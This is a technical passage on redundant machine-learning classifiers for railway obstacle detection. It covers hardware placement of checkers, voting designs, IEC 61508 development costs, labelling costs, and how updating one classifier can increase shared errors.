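A redundant design can lose its protection when engineers assign its parts to processors. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) presents a program that chooses the redundancy, the processor cores and the schedule together. Its examples are conventional signal-processing programs, but the placement rules also apply to learned classifiers. A checker that shares a core with the main program can catch some of that program's software errors, but a fault in the core can disable both. The checker needs a separate core to cover hardware faults as well, and at stricter safety levels the two cores must not share power or a clock.

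Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki's three-version voting design uses a different type of processor for each version, which covers faults in the processors and their compilers. They explicitly exclude design faults that recur in every version, and a shared blind spot for snow-covered trees is such a fault.

SafeDSE also generates part of the safety case. Between 49 and 62 percent of the claims at the ends of the argument's branches cite a completed check, such as one confirming that two programs run on separate hardware. SafeDSE marks the rest as unfinished. It cannot establish, for example, that a comparison will catch the faults that matter.

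Agreement between full copies can take longer than a short check. In a speech-processing example, when the checker took 30 percent of the main program's time, the processors could start a new cycle every 235 time units. With two full copies, the shortest cycle was 340 units, because the second copy's verdict had to return before the first copy could start again. Accepting the verdict one cycle later removed this limit, but the system then took up to two cycles to react to a fault.

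Development costs depend on how much of the system must meet the strictest safety level. Under IEC 61508, programs that share a core must all meet the highest level among them unless engineers show that they cannot interfere with each other. In one set of estimates that Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki use, SIL 3 software costs 5.18 times as much as software without a safety level, and SIL 1 software costs 1.13 times as much. If one program without a safety level costs 1 unit, three SIL 3 versions would cost 15.5 units, and a SIL 1 main program with two SIL 3 checkers would cost 11.5. Under another set of estimates, the costs are 5.1 and 4.5. Both comparisons assume that a checker is as large as the main program, so a simpler checker would save more.

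Power and cooling add to the train's costs because its three units have to run continuously. A recovery block's power supply still has to be large enough for the moments when every model runs. Separate training data may cost more than the computers. Gottschalk and colleagues put the cost of labelling every pixel of a picture at up to 22.50 euros. At that price, labelling 15,519 pictures, the number in the railway segmentation study, would cost about 350,000 euros, and three separate collections of that size more than a million. A conventional lidar checker needs no training data, though engineers still have to test it.

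### Updating one version

An update can improve one classifier and make the system worse. Suppose a train treats the track as clear only when two classifiers both report "clear". On a test set, each misses 100 obstacles, 20 of which both miss. The developer retrains one classifier, and it now misses only 60 obstacles, but the other classifier also misses 40 of those. The train's unsafe errors therefore double from 20 to 40, even though the retrained classifier makes 40 percent fewer errors.

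Retraining one classifier on data that another already uses can easily make their errors overlap more. Every update therefore requires a new test of the whole vote. In the train's layout, changing one classifier affects its overlap with eight others. The developer can store the other classifiers' answers to the test pictures, so only the updated one has to process them. If developers keep reusing the same pictures, they gradually choose models that suit that test, and its results become too optimistic, so the test set needs new pictures from time to time.

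Retraining can also produce a different model even when the developer changes nothing deliberately. Ladkin cites work by Ross Anderson's group showing that the order of the training data can affect a neural network's behavior. A developer who repeats the training after a software upgrade therefore cannot assume that the old joint error counts still apply. Thresholds and voting weights may also need adjustment, since the new model's scores may mean something different.

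Replacing classifiers also reduces the value of a long operating record. If the fleet has completed ten million hours without an unsafe error and the operator then replaces three classifiers, those hours were recorded on a different system. Before the change, the operator can run the new classifiers alongside the old ones, without giving the new ones control, and compare their answers. This tests the new models on real pictures, but it temporarily requires more computing power, and someone has to examine the disagreements.

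Developers can replace the learned detector without repeating the checker's proof, because that proof covers only the checker's own sensor and algorithm. This advantage shrinks if the checker uses the learned system's estimate of the track, as in Synergistic Simplex, because each update of that estimate then needs its own safety assessment.

If the operator updates the train's three units one at a time, the train runs for a while with one new unit and then with two. Tests of three old units together and of three new units together do not cover these mixtures, so the operator has to test them as well or keep the train out of service until all three units match.
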